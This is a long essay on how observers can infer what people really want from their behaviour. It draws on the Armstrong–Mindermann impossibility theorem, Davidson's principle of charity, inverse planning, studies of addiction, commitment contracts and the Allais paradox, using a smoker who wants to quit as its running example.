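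The weakest step in the argument is inferring that because the doctor's explanation is complicated, it must be more complicated than the smoker's behaviour. Her brain presumably contains something like wants and something like planning. If so, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might work by combining the two, and the doctor's explanation would be among the simplest.

The argument from reversed signs survives this objection, though it is less decisive than it looks. Even a small difference in length could matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit. Ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the proof doesn't show which version is longer, and it would be reckless to decide whether someone wants healthy lungs from such a small difference in length.

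### What her reasoning adds

An observer may also know something about how a person thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with two kings in her hand. The cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That hand is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

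She may want money, and call because she has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob, and call because she has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and wants him to win a lot of money and feel pleased with himself. The two aims are opposite in this hand, but on either explanation she acts rationally given her beliefs.

An observer can't tell from her call which explanation is right, but might be able to tell from the procedure in her head. In one procedure, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know what she wanted, provided they also knew what its parts stood for. That condition is hard to meet, because a label such as "chance of winning" can be wrong, and a brain has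 no labels.

In real life, we could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. If she folds a winning hand, she probably wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but they say we make a huge number of assumptions whenever we read people this way. For example, we assume that Alice understands the rules and wants the same thing in both hands.

For the smoker, the equivalent is to find out what she is thinking at the counter. A short, honest conversation could distinguish Beth, who underestimates the risk, from Carol, who dreads withdrawal.

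### Are the alternatives realistic?

Critics of the theorem think it allows far too many planners. In the proof, a planner can be any rule, but evolution has given human brains a particular structure. Someone who always acted against her own wants would need to know exactly what she wanted in order to avoid it, and she would soon die. Psychologists also know a good deal about which errors people make.

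This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that we know nothing about one another's wants. Armstrong (2020) also rejects that conclusion in *Learning human preferences*. But the critics' knowledge of evolution and psychology goes beyond the smoker's recorded behaviour, so they are supplying the kind of assumption that an observer needs, according to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as rational or worth wanting.

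Ruling out the absurd planners also does not settle the hardest disagreement, because the smoker could realistically have present bias or have wants that change at six o'clock.

A normative assumption can be short even when the wants it identifies are complicated. Suppose an agent runs on a program we can read. We might assume that if one part of the program scores outcomes and another part uses those scores to choose actions, then the scores represent what the agent wants. This rule fits in one sentence, but it could correctly identify wants that take millions of lines to write down. It wouldn't work on a human brain, which isn't so neatly divided, but it shows that an observer doesn't need a full description of someone's wants before looking for them.

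Armstrong's optimistic possibility is that a computer given a few labelled examples of human biases and preferences will be able to make sense of novels and psychology papers and work out the rest for itself. The pessimistic one is that biases and preferences are too tangled together for a few examples to separate them.

He points out that anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on the price someone will pay, is formally very similar to a taste. Suppose people pay more for chocolates after writing down a high number, more when the seller is polite, and more when the chocolates are delicious. In each case, changing one detail changes the price. Almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the flavour a preference, and people would probably disagree about the politeness. But the prices alone don't show which effects are biases and which are preferences.

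The post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* applies the point to clickbait. Programmers can teach a computer to recognise photographs of dogs because dogs have a fairly objective definition. However, clickbait is roughly whatever people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so a programmer can't label an example without first deciding what the reader wants.

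### Charity

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked how we understand language. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how someone could begin to interpret a speaker whose language nobody had translated. What a speaker says depends both on what he believes and on what his words mean, and the listener doesn't know either. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

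Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. To interpret people at all, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true and that most of what they do makes sense given their beliefs and desires. If we suppose that a speaker is wrong about nearly everything, we no longer have any reason to think we know what he is talking about. Davidson meant charity as a requirement for interpretation, rather than as a kindness or a discovery that people are reasonable.

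The principle of charity rules out interpreting Beth's smoking as self-defeating or as a reflex, but it allows for particular mistakes. She can be wrong about the risk of smoking only because she is right about much else, including what cigarettes are and what lungs do.

It is harder to say how much charity is warranted. Complete charity would take us back to the view that everybody always does what they most want. It would also mean treating Beth as unusually indifferent to illness, when she has only got a number wrong.

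Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that we should sometimes prefer to interpret people as mistaken. Suppose a man at a party says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at someone who isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. It is much more sensible to suppose that the glass fooled the speaker than to make his remark true by taking it to be about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed that we should interpret other people as thinking much as we would in their position, mistakes included.

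This suggests that an observer should attribute a mistake to someone only if he can explain how she came to make it. He can do this for Beth if she learned her figure from a misleading advertisement, and for the smoker with present bias because most people put off unpleasant things. He has no such explanation for a woman who has smoked contentedly for thirty years and never tried to stop. Anyone who says she secretly wants to quit has to explain what has been preventing her.

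If people vary as much as Szasz thought, an observer who follows Grandy's proposal and imagines himself in someone else's position may mistake his own wants for that person's.

### Inverse planning

In 2011 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people infer what someone wants by showing them animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visited the campus, but there were only two parking spaces. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

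Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum reproduced these judgements with a method called inverse planning. It assumes that the student takes whatever route is most likely to get him what he wants, given what he believes, apart from some random error. The computer calculates how likely his route would be under each combination of wants and beliefs, then uses the results to infer which combinations are likely given the route he took. As an invented example, suppose that people who like Korean food best would take this route one time in twenty, as would people who like Lebanese food best, while people who like Mexican food best would take it twelve times in twenty. If the three tastes were equally common, the chance that he likes Mexican food best would be 12/14, or about 86%. The real calculations closely matched people's judgements about the student's wants, but matched their judgements about his beliefs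 less closely.

This method goes wrong when someone's errors are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats each cigarette as a random error will, after enough of them, infer that she prefers to smoke. They therefore added false beliefs and weakness in the face of temptation to the program's possible explanations.

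In one example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She probably preferred the café when she set out and didn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be. In another version, she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because she knows she would be tempted. If a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and thought the noodle shop was open.

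When a walker ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, the computer still estimated a 59% chance that she preferred the café. When it could not use temptation as an explanation, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips on which the walker went to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

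This is good evidence that the method captures how people judge one another, but weaker evidence that their judgements are correct, because the people and the computer make similar assumptions. The computer's possible explanations don't include the walker being self-defeating. Like the long-run criterion, the computer also excludes present bias from the walker's preferences, so by definition it treats her earlier plan as what she prefers.

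Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that an irrational person can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational one, as long as the observer has the right model of her irrationality. If the walker were perfectly rational and went to the café, we would learn only that she liked it more than the doughnut shop. Because she set out for the café and then gave in to the doughnuts, we also learn that she doesn't like it very much more. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very slightly wrong model of how wants lead to behaviour can produce very large errors about the wants.

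### Recent work on biased choosers

Several papers from 2026 clarify the role of these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose we assume only that her choices fall short of her best option by less and less, on average, as she learns. We can then find out which kind of film she likes best, but not necessarily how much more she likes it than the others. To learn that as well, we have to assume that she ends up choosing each kind of film more often the more she likes it, according to a particular formula. The stronger assumption lets us conclude more from the same choices.

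In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result like Armstrong and Mindermann's without using any absurd planners. Suppose 30% of the meals at a café are good. A biased customer experiences 90% of the good meals as good, but also half of the bad ones. She therefore thinks she has had a good meal 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62% of the time. She will choose where to eat exactly as an unbiased customer would if 62% of the café's meals really were good. An observer who sees only where she eats can only guess whether she is biased, and in simulations the best available methods were right half the time. An observer who also knew how good the meals were could tell whether she was biased.

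Confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes, can be easier to detect. If someone arranges for a customer to have one bad meal after another, an unbiased customer will soon go elsewhere, but one with a strong confirmation bias will keep coming back. In the simulations, this test distinguished the two kinds of customer within 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues haven't tried it on people, and they say nobody should fabricate outcomes to do so. The test also works only if we already know that the customer has either this bias or none. Otherwise, we could wrongly attribute confirmation bias to a customer who keeps coming back because she is fond of the waiter.

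Companies that build chatbots face the same problem when they ask people to compare two answers and train the chatbot to give the kind that people prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to a judgement when the person making it is likely to be biased. This is a form of preference purification, and it assumes that a true preference lies behind each biased judgement. The experiments on constructed preferences give some reason to doubt that assumption.

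In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to express preferences in the way a given model assumes they do. Participants compared short clips of a game in which a car loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains fifty for reaching the goal. Someone could reasonably prefer the clip in which the car earns more points, or the one in which it makes better decisions. Participants trained to use one of these standards mostly did so, and in some cases rewording the question was enough. The points were the same throughout, so the results show how much a stated preference can depend on what people think they are supposed to be judging.

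### Approval and the "true self"

Observers also tend to attribute wants that they approve of. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that participants were more likely to see a person's "true self", who he really is deep down, in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad.

Participants' own values also affected their judgments. One experiment described a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to say that the attraction expressed his true self. People took whichever side of him they approved of to be his true self, so their judgments didn't depend on a general theory that feelings go deeper than beliefs.

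This tendency isn't always a mistake. If most people want to be healthy and to treat others decently, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a stranger does too. But the tendency also makes agreement between observers weaker evidence of what someone wants. Nearly everyone who hears about the smoker may feel that deep down she wants to quit, partly because they think she should.

Observers' own values and experience may also explain some of the disagreement between Caplan and his critics about what people want. Someone who admires independence may think a drinker is doing what he wants, while someone who treats alcoholics may think the same drinker wants to quit. Neither impression is strong evidence until we know what would have changed it.

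### What an observer should do

A doctor who thinks her patient really wants to quit smoking should first write down her assumptions. She may be assuming that the patient is honest, that the patient understands the risk, and that the craving isn't part of what the patient wants. She can then drop each assumption in turn and see whether her conclusion still follows. If the patient was only being polite, past attempts to quit are still some evidence of wanting to. If the patient has the risk wrong, the true figure will probably be more alarming, unless the patient had been overestimating it. But if the craving is part of what the patient wants, the doctor's conclusion no longer follows. She therefore has to defend her assumption about the craving, and more records of the patient's purchases won't help her do that.

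She should also look for different kinds of evidence, since purchases mislead when the buyer is tempted or misinformed, and statements mislead when the truth is embarrassing. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same wants but have different biases, the differences between them should help us identify those biases. This seems sensible, though it can't reveal a bias that affects both equally.

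Evidence about beliefs is often the easiest to get. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win their service games. The economists could then infer what the players believed about their chances from where they chose to serve. Conversely, someone who knows what a person believes can learn more about what she wants from what she does. The doctor could identify Beth in a minute by asking how dangerous she thinks smoking is.

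Finally, the doctor should check whether she thinks the plan shows what the smoker really wants only because she approves of it. She can imagine someone who behaves in the same way but whose plan she dislikes. Suppose a woman from a strict religious family resolves every morning to give up reading novels, reads one every evening, and feels ashamed the next day. Her behaviour follows the same pattern as the smoker's, yet many people who think that the smoker's plan shows what she really wants would say that this woman really wants to read.

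There may be a good reason to treat the two women differently. The reader's shame might disappear if she left her family, whereas cigarettes would harm the smoker wherever she lived. But that is a claim about why each woman has her plan, and the doctor would need to check whether it is true. If the doctor's only reason is that smoking is bad for people and novels aren't, she is giving her own opinion of what the two women should want.

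## What incentives, commitment devices and second thoughts show

A doctor who can't learn enough from a smoker's purchases can look at how people behave in unusual conditions. Researchers have paid drug users to stop, offered smokers contracts that fine them if they fail to quit, and shown people that two of their choices conflict to see which one they would change. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a perfectly self-defeating smoker could still fit all the results. But if we assume that people are at least roughly trying to get what they want, the three views predict different results.

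| | If her preference is unusual | If her choice is a mistake | If she has no settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pays her to abstain | She abstains if the pay is high enough | She abstains if the pay is high enough | She may abstain, depending on how the offer is worded |
| She can sign up for a fine if she smokes | She declines | She signs, if she expects to weaken | Her answer depends on when and how someone asks |
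| She learns that two of her choices conflict | She stands by both | She corrects the one that was wrong | She changes whichever one the situation favours changing |

Payment hardly separates the views, although Caplan relies on it most. The contract and the conflict are better tests.

### Paying people to stop

Cocaine rewards healthy laboratory animals in much the same way as food, water and sex, according to Stephen Higgins, a psychologist at the University of Vermont. If so, some other reward might compete with it. In a 1994 trial, he and his colleagues gave counselling to 40 people who had come to a clinic for cocaine dependence. Half of them also got a voucher whenever a urine test showed no cocaine. The first clean test earned $2.50, each further one in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, and a failed test reset the value to $2.50. Patients with vouchers went an average of 11.7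 weeks in a row without cocaine, against 6 weeks for the others. Similar schemes have worked for other drugs, though the benefit usually shrinks once the payments end.

Tierney's *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts* describes how Carl Hart, a psychologist at Columbia University, offered drug users a choice between crack and money. Each participant smoked a first dose in the morning, blindfolded so that he couldn't see its size. Several times that day, he could choose between the same dose again and a reward such as $5, paid when he left the hospital. HuffPost reports that participants usually chose $5 over a small dose and a large dose over $5, but always chose $20. AlterNet's *Crack addicts make surprisingly rational decisions, fascinating study reveals* (2013) reports that methamphetamine users also always took the $20, even though they had to wait weeks for it.

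Choosing delayed money over an immediate dose doesn't rule out present bias. Suppose a man gives the future half the weight he gives the present, and a large dose is worth $4 to him now. The delayed $5 is worth only $2.50 to him, so he takes the crack, but the delayed $20 is worth $10, so he takes the money. A man with no present bias who valued the dose at $10 would make the same two choices. Hart's results rule out only a craving so strong that no later reward can outweigh it.

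These results also come from an unusual setting. In WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction*, Hart describes a calm laboratory and a locked ward, where participants could earn more than they usually could on the street. No dealers phoned them, and no friends were smoking in the next room.

People with addictions also quit when no experimenter pays them. In 1962 Charles Winick noticed that many heroin users had dropped off a government list of known addicts, and he concluded that they had recovered. But Science News' *The addiction paradox* points out that some may have died or learned to avoid the police. Gene Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, later reanalysed four national surveys of psychiatric disorders and found that many people quit without formal treatment.

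Heyman estimates that half of the people who become dependent on cocaine are no longer dependent after about four years, and half of those who become dependent on alcohol after about sixteen. Each year, about 16% of those still dependent on cocaine quit, as do about 4% of those still dependent on alcohol. These rates stay roughly constant over time, so a long history of use doesn't seem to make quitting less likely. People often quit because of money, trouble with the law, or a wish for their family's respect. Surveys miss people who are dead, homeless or in prison, though, so these figures probably overstate how common recovery is. About 5% of the dependent cocaine users were still using heavily well into their forties.

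Smokers respond to incentives too, and buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises. All this is strong evidence against the idea that addiction is a reflex. Caplan is right that most heavy users can refuse the drug in at least some conditions. But the evidence on incentives doesn't support his further claim that they are doing what they want. A man who bites his nails would probably stop for $20 an hour, but he might also be delighted to stop for nothing. Paying him would show that he can stop while he is being paid, not that he wants to bite his nails the rest of the time.

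An experimenter who paid Ann and the smoker with present bias to stop smoking would learn how much money each required, but not which of them endorsed her own smoking. The size of the payment is little help in judging this, because a person can hate a strong craving or be content with a weak one.

### Pickard and the empty cage

The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who spent ten years as a therapist in a clinic for people with personality disorders, tries to explain in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) why people keep using drugs even when it does them terrible harm. Her title refers to experiments in which a rat, alone in a cage, keeps pressing a lever for cocaine until it dies. The rat had nothing else to do, but many people took these experiments as proof that cocaine destroys the ability to choose. In Die Zeit's *Wer den Social-Media-Konsum einschränken will,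 braucht einen Ersatz* (2026), Pickard describes later experiments in which a second lever gave the rat sweetened water or time to play with another rat. Given such a choice, most rats leave the cocaine alone.

Pickard argues that addiction is neither a brain disease nor a moral failing. She doesn't think one explanation covers everybody. Some people use drugs to escape misery, and some have come to think of themselves as addicts and don't know who they would be if they stopped. In an interview with The Spectator, she said using a drug can make a kind of sense even when it seems to be killing you.

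Pickard's argument resembles Caplan's, but Pickard draws a different conclusion. Caplan takes a drinker's options as given and infers that he likes drink unusually strongly. Pickard asks what other options he had. The rat in the empty cage prefers cocaine to nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that it has the life it wants. A homeless man may likewise prefer heroin to a night of cold and bad memories. We can infer from his choice how he ranks those two things, but very little about how he would rank heroin against a flat and a job.

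Pickard's account explains why Hart's participants could turn down crack for $20, and why Alexander thinks many drinkers who look contented would accept another way of coping. It works less well for the surgeon with a good salary and a loving family who becomes addicted to painkillers. Pickard can say the surgeon needs a different explanation, but a theory that allows a different explanation for each person is hard to test. The account's clearest prediction is that giving people something better to do should work more reliably than warning them. Pickard applies this to phones as well, saying that anyone who wants to cut down on social media needs a substitute.

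### Betting against oneself

We can learn more from someone who signs a contract under which they can only lose money than from someone who accepts a free voucher, because almost everybody likes a free voucher and far fewer people would want such a contract.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a commitment contract. A smoker who accepted paid money into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. She got her money back if she passed, and it went to charity if she failed.

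A woman who always carries out her plans has no use for this account. If she plans to quit smoking, she will quit without the account, which only keeps her from using her money in the meantime. If she plans to keep smoking, she will lose the money.

Yet 11% of the smokers accepted. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer. If the offer made no difference to those who turned it down, it made those who accepted about 27 percentage points more likely to pass (3 divided by 0.11). Giné and colleagues tested people again without warning at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake, and the difference was still there.

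These smokers probably weren't professing regret to avoid blame, which is how Caplan explains much of what alcoholics say. A smoker who wanted to look respectable could have kept her money and simply told the interviewer that she hoped to quit. Caplan could use his idea of meta-preferences to say that those who signed were paying to change what they wanted, but he would then be conceding that they didn't endorse the preference they had.

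Still, 89% said no, which fits Caplan's point about the small size of stickK, a company that offers similar contracts online. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Dean Karlan, one of the economists who ran the Philippine trial, was president of stickK, and that Jonathan Zinman sat on its research advisory board. Both had an interest in a good result, though the urine tests make wishful thinking harder to suspect.

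Low demand is weaker evidence for Caplan than it looks. For the smoker with present bias, a pack scores −2 the day before and 1 in the evening. Suppose she stakes 3 units, which she will lose tomorrow if she smokes tonight. Because she halves tomorrow's losses, the pack now scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the evening. She stays away from the shop and keeps her stake.

But she will sign only if she expects to weaken. If she believes she will feel tomorrow evening as she does now, she expects to refuse the pack anyway and sees no point in the contract. The stake also has to be large enough. If she puts up only 1 unit, the pack scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she smokes and loses her stake as well. A smoker who has failed four times before may refuse to sign because she expects this to happen, and someone else may not trust the bank.

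A refusal to sign is much harder to interpret than a signature. A woman might refuse because she likes smoking, overestimates her willpower, or knows how weak it is.

#### Locking the phone

Commitment devices are more popular when they cost less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied people's use of social media and other apps on their phones. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes the experiment, which had 1,933 participants and stages of three weeks each. Some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately. Some could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one stage.

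Setting a limit was optional, and a person who used her phone exactly as much as she wanted would have had no reason to do it. Most of those who got the tool used it, and on average it cut their phone use by about 22 minutes a day. The bonus cut use by about 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, people who had received it still used these apps about 19 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

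Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it started. Under Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction, they should have begun cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues found signs that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own lack of self-control. This is more direct evidence against the model than the old cigarette sales figures could be in its favor, because the experimenters decided who would hear about a bonus.

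Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model, which counts any use beyond what people would choose in advance as a failure of self-control. Someone who thinks people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them could accept all the study's measurements and still reject the estimate.

People's own reports support the economists' reading. Allcott and colleagues note in a 2026 summary of the work that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that both the limits and the bonus brought participants' screen time closer to what they had called ideal, and that participants said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones. However, participants knew what the experiment was about and may have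 given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The results are awkward for Sugden's idea that economists should give people as many opportunities as possible, because someone who locks an app is choosing to have fewer. Sugden could reply that the lock is itself an opportunity, but then he has to say whether a person's opportunities should depend on what she wants in the morning, when she sets the limit, or at midnight, when she wants to break it.

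### Happier smokers

Governments can tax cigarettes whether or not smokers ask them to. In Becker and Murphy's model, the tax leaves a smoker worse off because it raises the price of something she had good reason to buy. If she has present bias, the tax may leave her better off by keeping her from smoking when she had planned not to. She buys fewer cigarettes in either case, so sales can't show whether the tax helped her. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) therefore looked for other evidence in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*

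Gruber and Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to surveys from the United States and Canada in which people rated their own happiness. Because a tax changes who still smokes, they estimated who was likely to smoke and compared those people with everyone else, rather than comparing smokers with non-smokers. In both countries, higher taxes were associated with greater happiness among likely smokers. They concluded that present bias describes smoking better than rational addiction does.

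This is some of the best evidence that many smokers would be glad to have smoked less. It doesn't depend on a contract that few people sign, and people answering a general question about happiness have no reason to try to please an anti-smoking researcher. But likely smokers differ from other people in other ways too. If a state that raised its cigarette tax also spent more on services they used, that might have made them happier. Average happiness can also rise while some smokers end up worse off. Ann would pay more for every pack and get nothing in return, while other smokers gained enough to outweigh her loss.

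Happiness isn't the same as considered interests either. A woman might, on reflection, prefer a shorter life with cigarettes and accept being a little less cheerful.

### Second thoughts

A smoker who changes her mind may have learned something new or may just have stopped craving a cigarette. Cleaner evidence would come from people who change their minds only because they have noticed a conflict between their own choices.

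The best-known case involves Leonard Savage, an American statistician who helped to found the modern theory of rational choice. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked him about some imaginary gambles. Savage later set them out as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
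| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under Savage's own "sure-thing principle", we should ignore outcomes that will be the same whatever we choose, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

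When Savage saw this, he switched from D to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original choice was not an error. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who picks D and draws it was probably going to get nothing anyway.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether ordinary people would side with Savage. They gave students similar gambles, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the study had only 29 students and used no real money.

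But Humphrey and Kruse, whose experiments Herweg and colleagues discuss, got a similar result with 147 students and real payments. The share of students who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, though many individuals switched. Savage's argument led 53% of those who began by breaking the principle to follow it, and Allais's led 36% of those who began by following it to switch to his pattern.

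#### Letting people choose the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested which rules people accept before anyone argues with them. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, drawn with coloured circles, and asked whether they would like each rule to make a choice for them. About 85% said yes. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, which about 10% accepted.

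One rule of rational choice is that adding an option you don't want shouldn't change your choice between the others. Suppose a student can choose a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6, or a 20% chance of $7. He picks the 20% chance of $10, perhaps because it is obviously better than the 20% chance of $7. But when the 20% chance of $7 is removed, he picks the 40% chance of $6.

Students who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as students who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed students each choice that conflicted with a rule they had accepted, and told them they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Students changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, left both as they were in 37%, and made some other change in 3%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the students' own standards.

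This is what the mistake view predicts, but the result is fragile. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle. When people had accepted this rule and then broken it, they changed their choice to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for the opposite rule. Some people may have been willing to follow any rule that appeared on the screen.

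Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. People were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the sensible rule than its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about unwanted options. The researchers then tested the second rule on 451 new participants. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for people who had accepted and broken its opposite. The effect is therefore real for this rule but smaller than it first appeared, and most people still left the conflict unresolved.

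Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment in ways that made it easier to side with Allais. They left out the silly rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better than they are. They also set the gambles side by side so that people could see what they might regret. For example:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
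| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two gambles each give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the usual standard. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. She might choose the second to avoid that.

Everyone could then review all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if she rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Among 237 students, about 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For the rule tested with the two gambles above, intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common.

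But people don't always endorse the choices they persist in. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that people kept choosing gambles that were worse by this standard even after training that should have helped them notice. Some may have had a reason, but others probably still didn't see the problem.

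#### Finding a preference or making one

When Savage switched from D to C, he may have discovered what he had preferred all along, or he may have formed a new preference because he wanted to be consistent. He could have become equally consistent by keeping D and switching from A to B, and the sure-thing principle allows either change. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) found nothing wrong with his reasoning as reasoning, but they deny that it supports economists' claims about hidden preferences.

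One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rules had troubled her most, and that she ended up "switching them all back to what the rule would pick for me". She sounds more like someone who couldn't decide and was glad of help than someone who had rediscovered a preference she already had.

*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2024) offers better support for the mistake view. The study gave people well-known puzzles in two forms, the usual one and one that focused on the situations where the choice would make a difference. People often chose differently in the two forms, and this accounted for much of their apparently irrational behaviour. If the usual form led people to overlook something relevant, we have a reason to trust the other one. A defender of constructed preferences who says that each form produced its own preference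 would have to explain why a form that makes the consequences easier to see deserves no extra weight.

We could test whether revision uncovers an existing preference by randomly assigning people arguments on different sides. If they already have a preference, careful thought should lead them to it whichever argument they read first. The students in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment moved in both directions, which suggests that many had no firm view. But each student read only the argument against their own choice, so we don't know where the same student would have ended up after reading the opposite argument.

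### Which view fits which behaviour

Caplan's view fits a heavy user who has decent alternatives, cuts back when the price rises, never asks for help and has no interest in a contract. If his alternatives are poor, Pickard's account is better, because the user's choice shows only that he prefers the drug to a bad life without it. Caplan's view also fits many of Herweg's students, who stood by their choices after reviewing them and the rule.

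The mistake view best explains why the smokers put up their own money and the phone users locked their own apps. Both groups made some sacrifice to act on their wish to change, and the smokers stayed off cigarettes after the financial incentive ended. The view also explains why the student changes his mind when he notices that a useless third option swayed him.

Constructed preferences seem most common in choices between unfamiliar gambles of nearly equal value. When people accept a rule and then break it, some change the choice, some drop the rule, and many leave both alone. It would be rash to treat any of these responses as what they really wanted. A smoker's wish to quit is usually different, because she has had years to think about it and may have tried several times.

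The doctor could offer such a smoker the Philippine contract. If the smoker signs, that is good evidence that her evening purchases go against what she wants. If she refuses, the doctor still has to ask why.

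## Changing someone's mind and overriding their interests

The contract is a good test only while the smoker's wish to quit doesn't change. Suppose an advertising campaign persuades her that smoking is part of being a free spirit. She no longer wants to quit, and when the doctor offers her the contract a year later, she cheerfully turns it down. The campaign has harmed her if we judge by what she wanted before it, but helped her if we judge by what she wants now.

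Neither standard works on its own. If we always judge by the earlier view, a friend who talks a man out of a feud has harmed him, because he used to want to continue it. But always judging by the later view would mean that nobody does wrong by changing a person's mind, as long as the person ends up fully persuaded.

The following invented case is harder for theories of considered interests to account for than an advertisement is. Ruth moves to a new city at 23, knows nobody, and starts going to a retreat centre whose owner, Martin, is kind to her. He asks for small favours, then for her weekends, and occasionally mentions that her old friends don't understand her. Three years later she works sixty hours a week for him without pay, has given him her savings and sees nobody else. She says calmly that she can't imagine a better life, though at 23 the prospect of this one would have horrified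 her.

A nun may also work without pay, own nothing and rarely see her old friends. A useful theory should imply that something is wrong in Ruth's case, but not in every convent.

### What a better-informed self would want

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described how a person might arrive at her considered interests. He asked which of her desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind while nobody praised, scolded or rewarded her.

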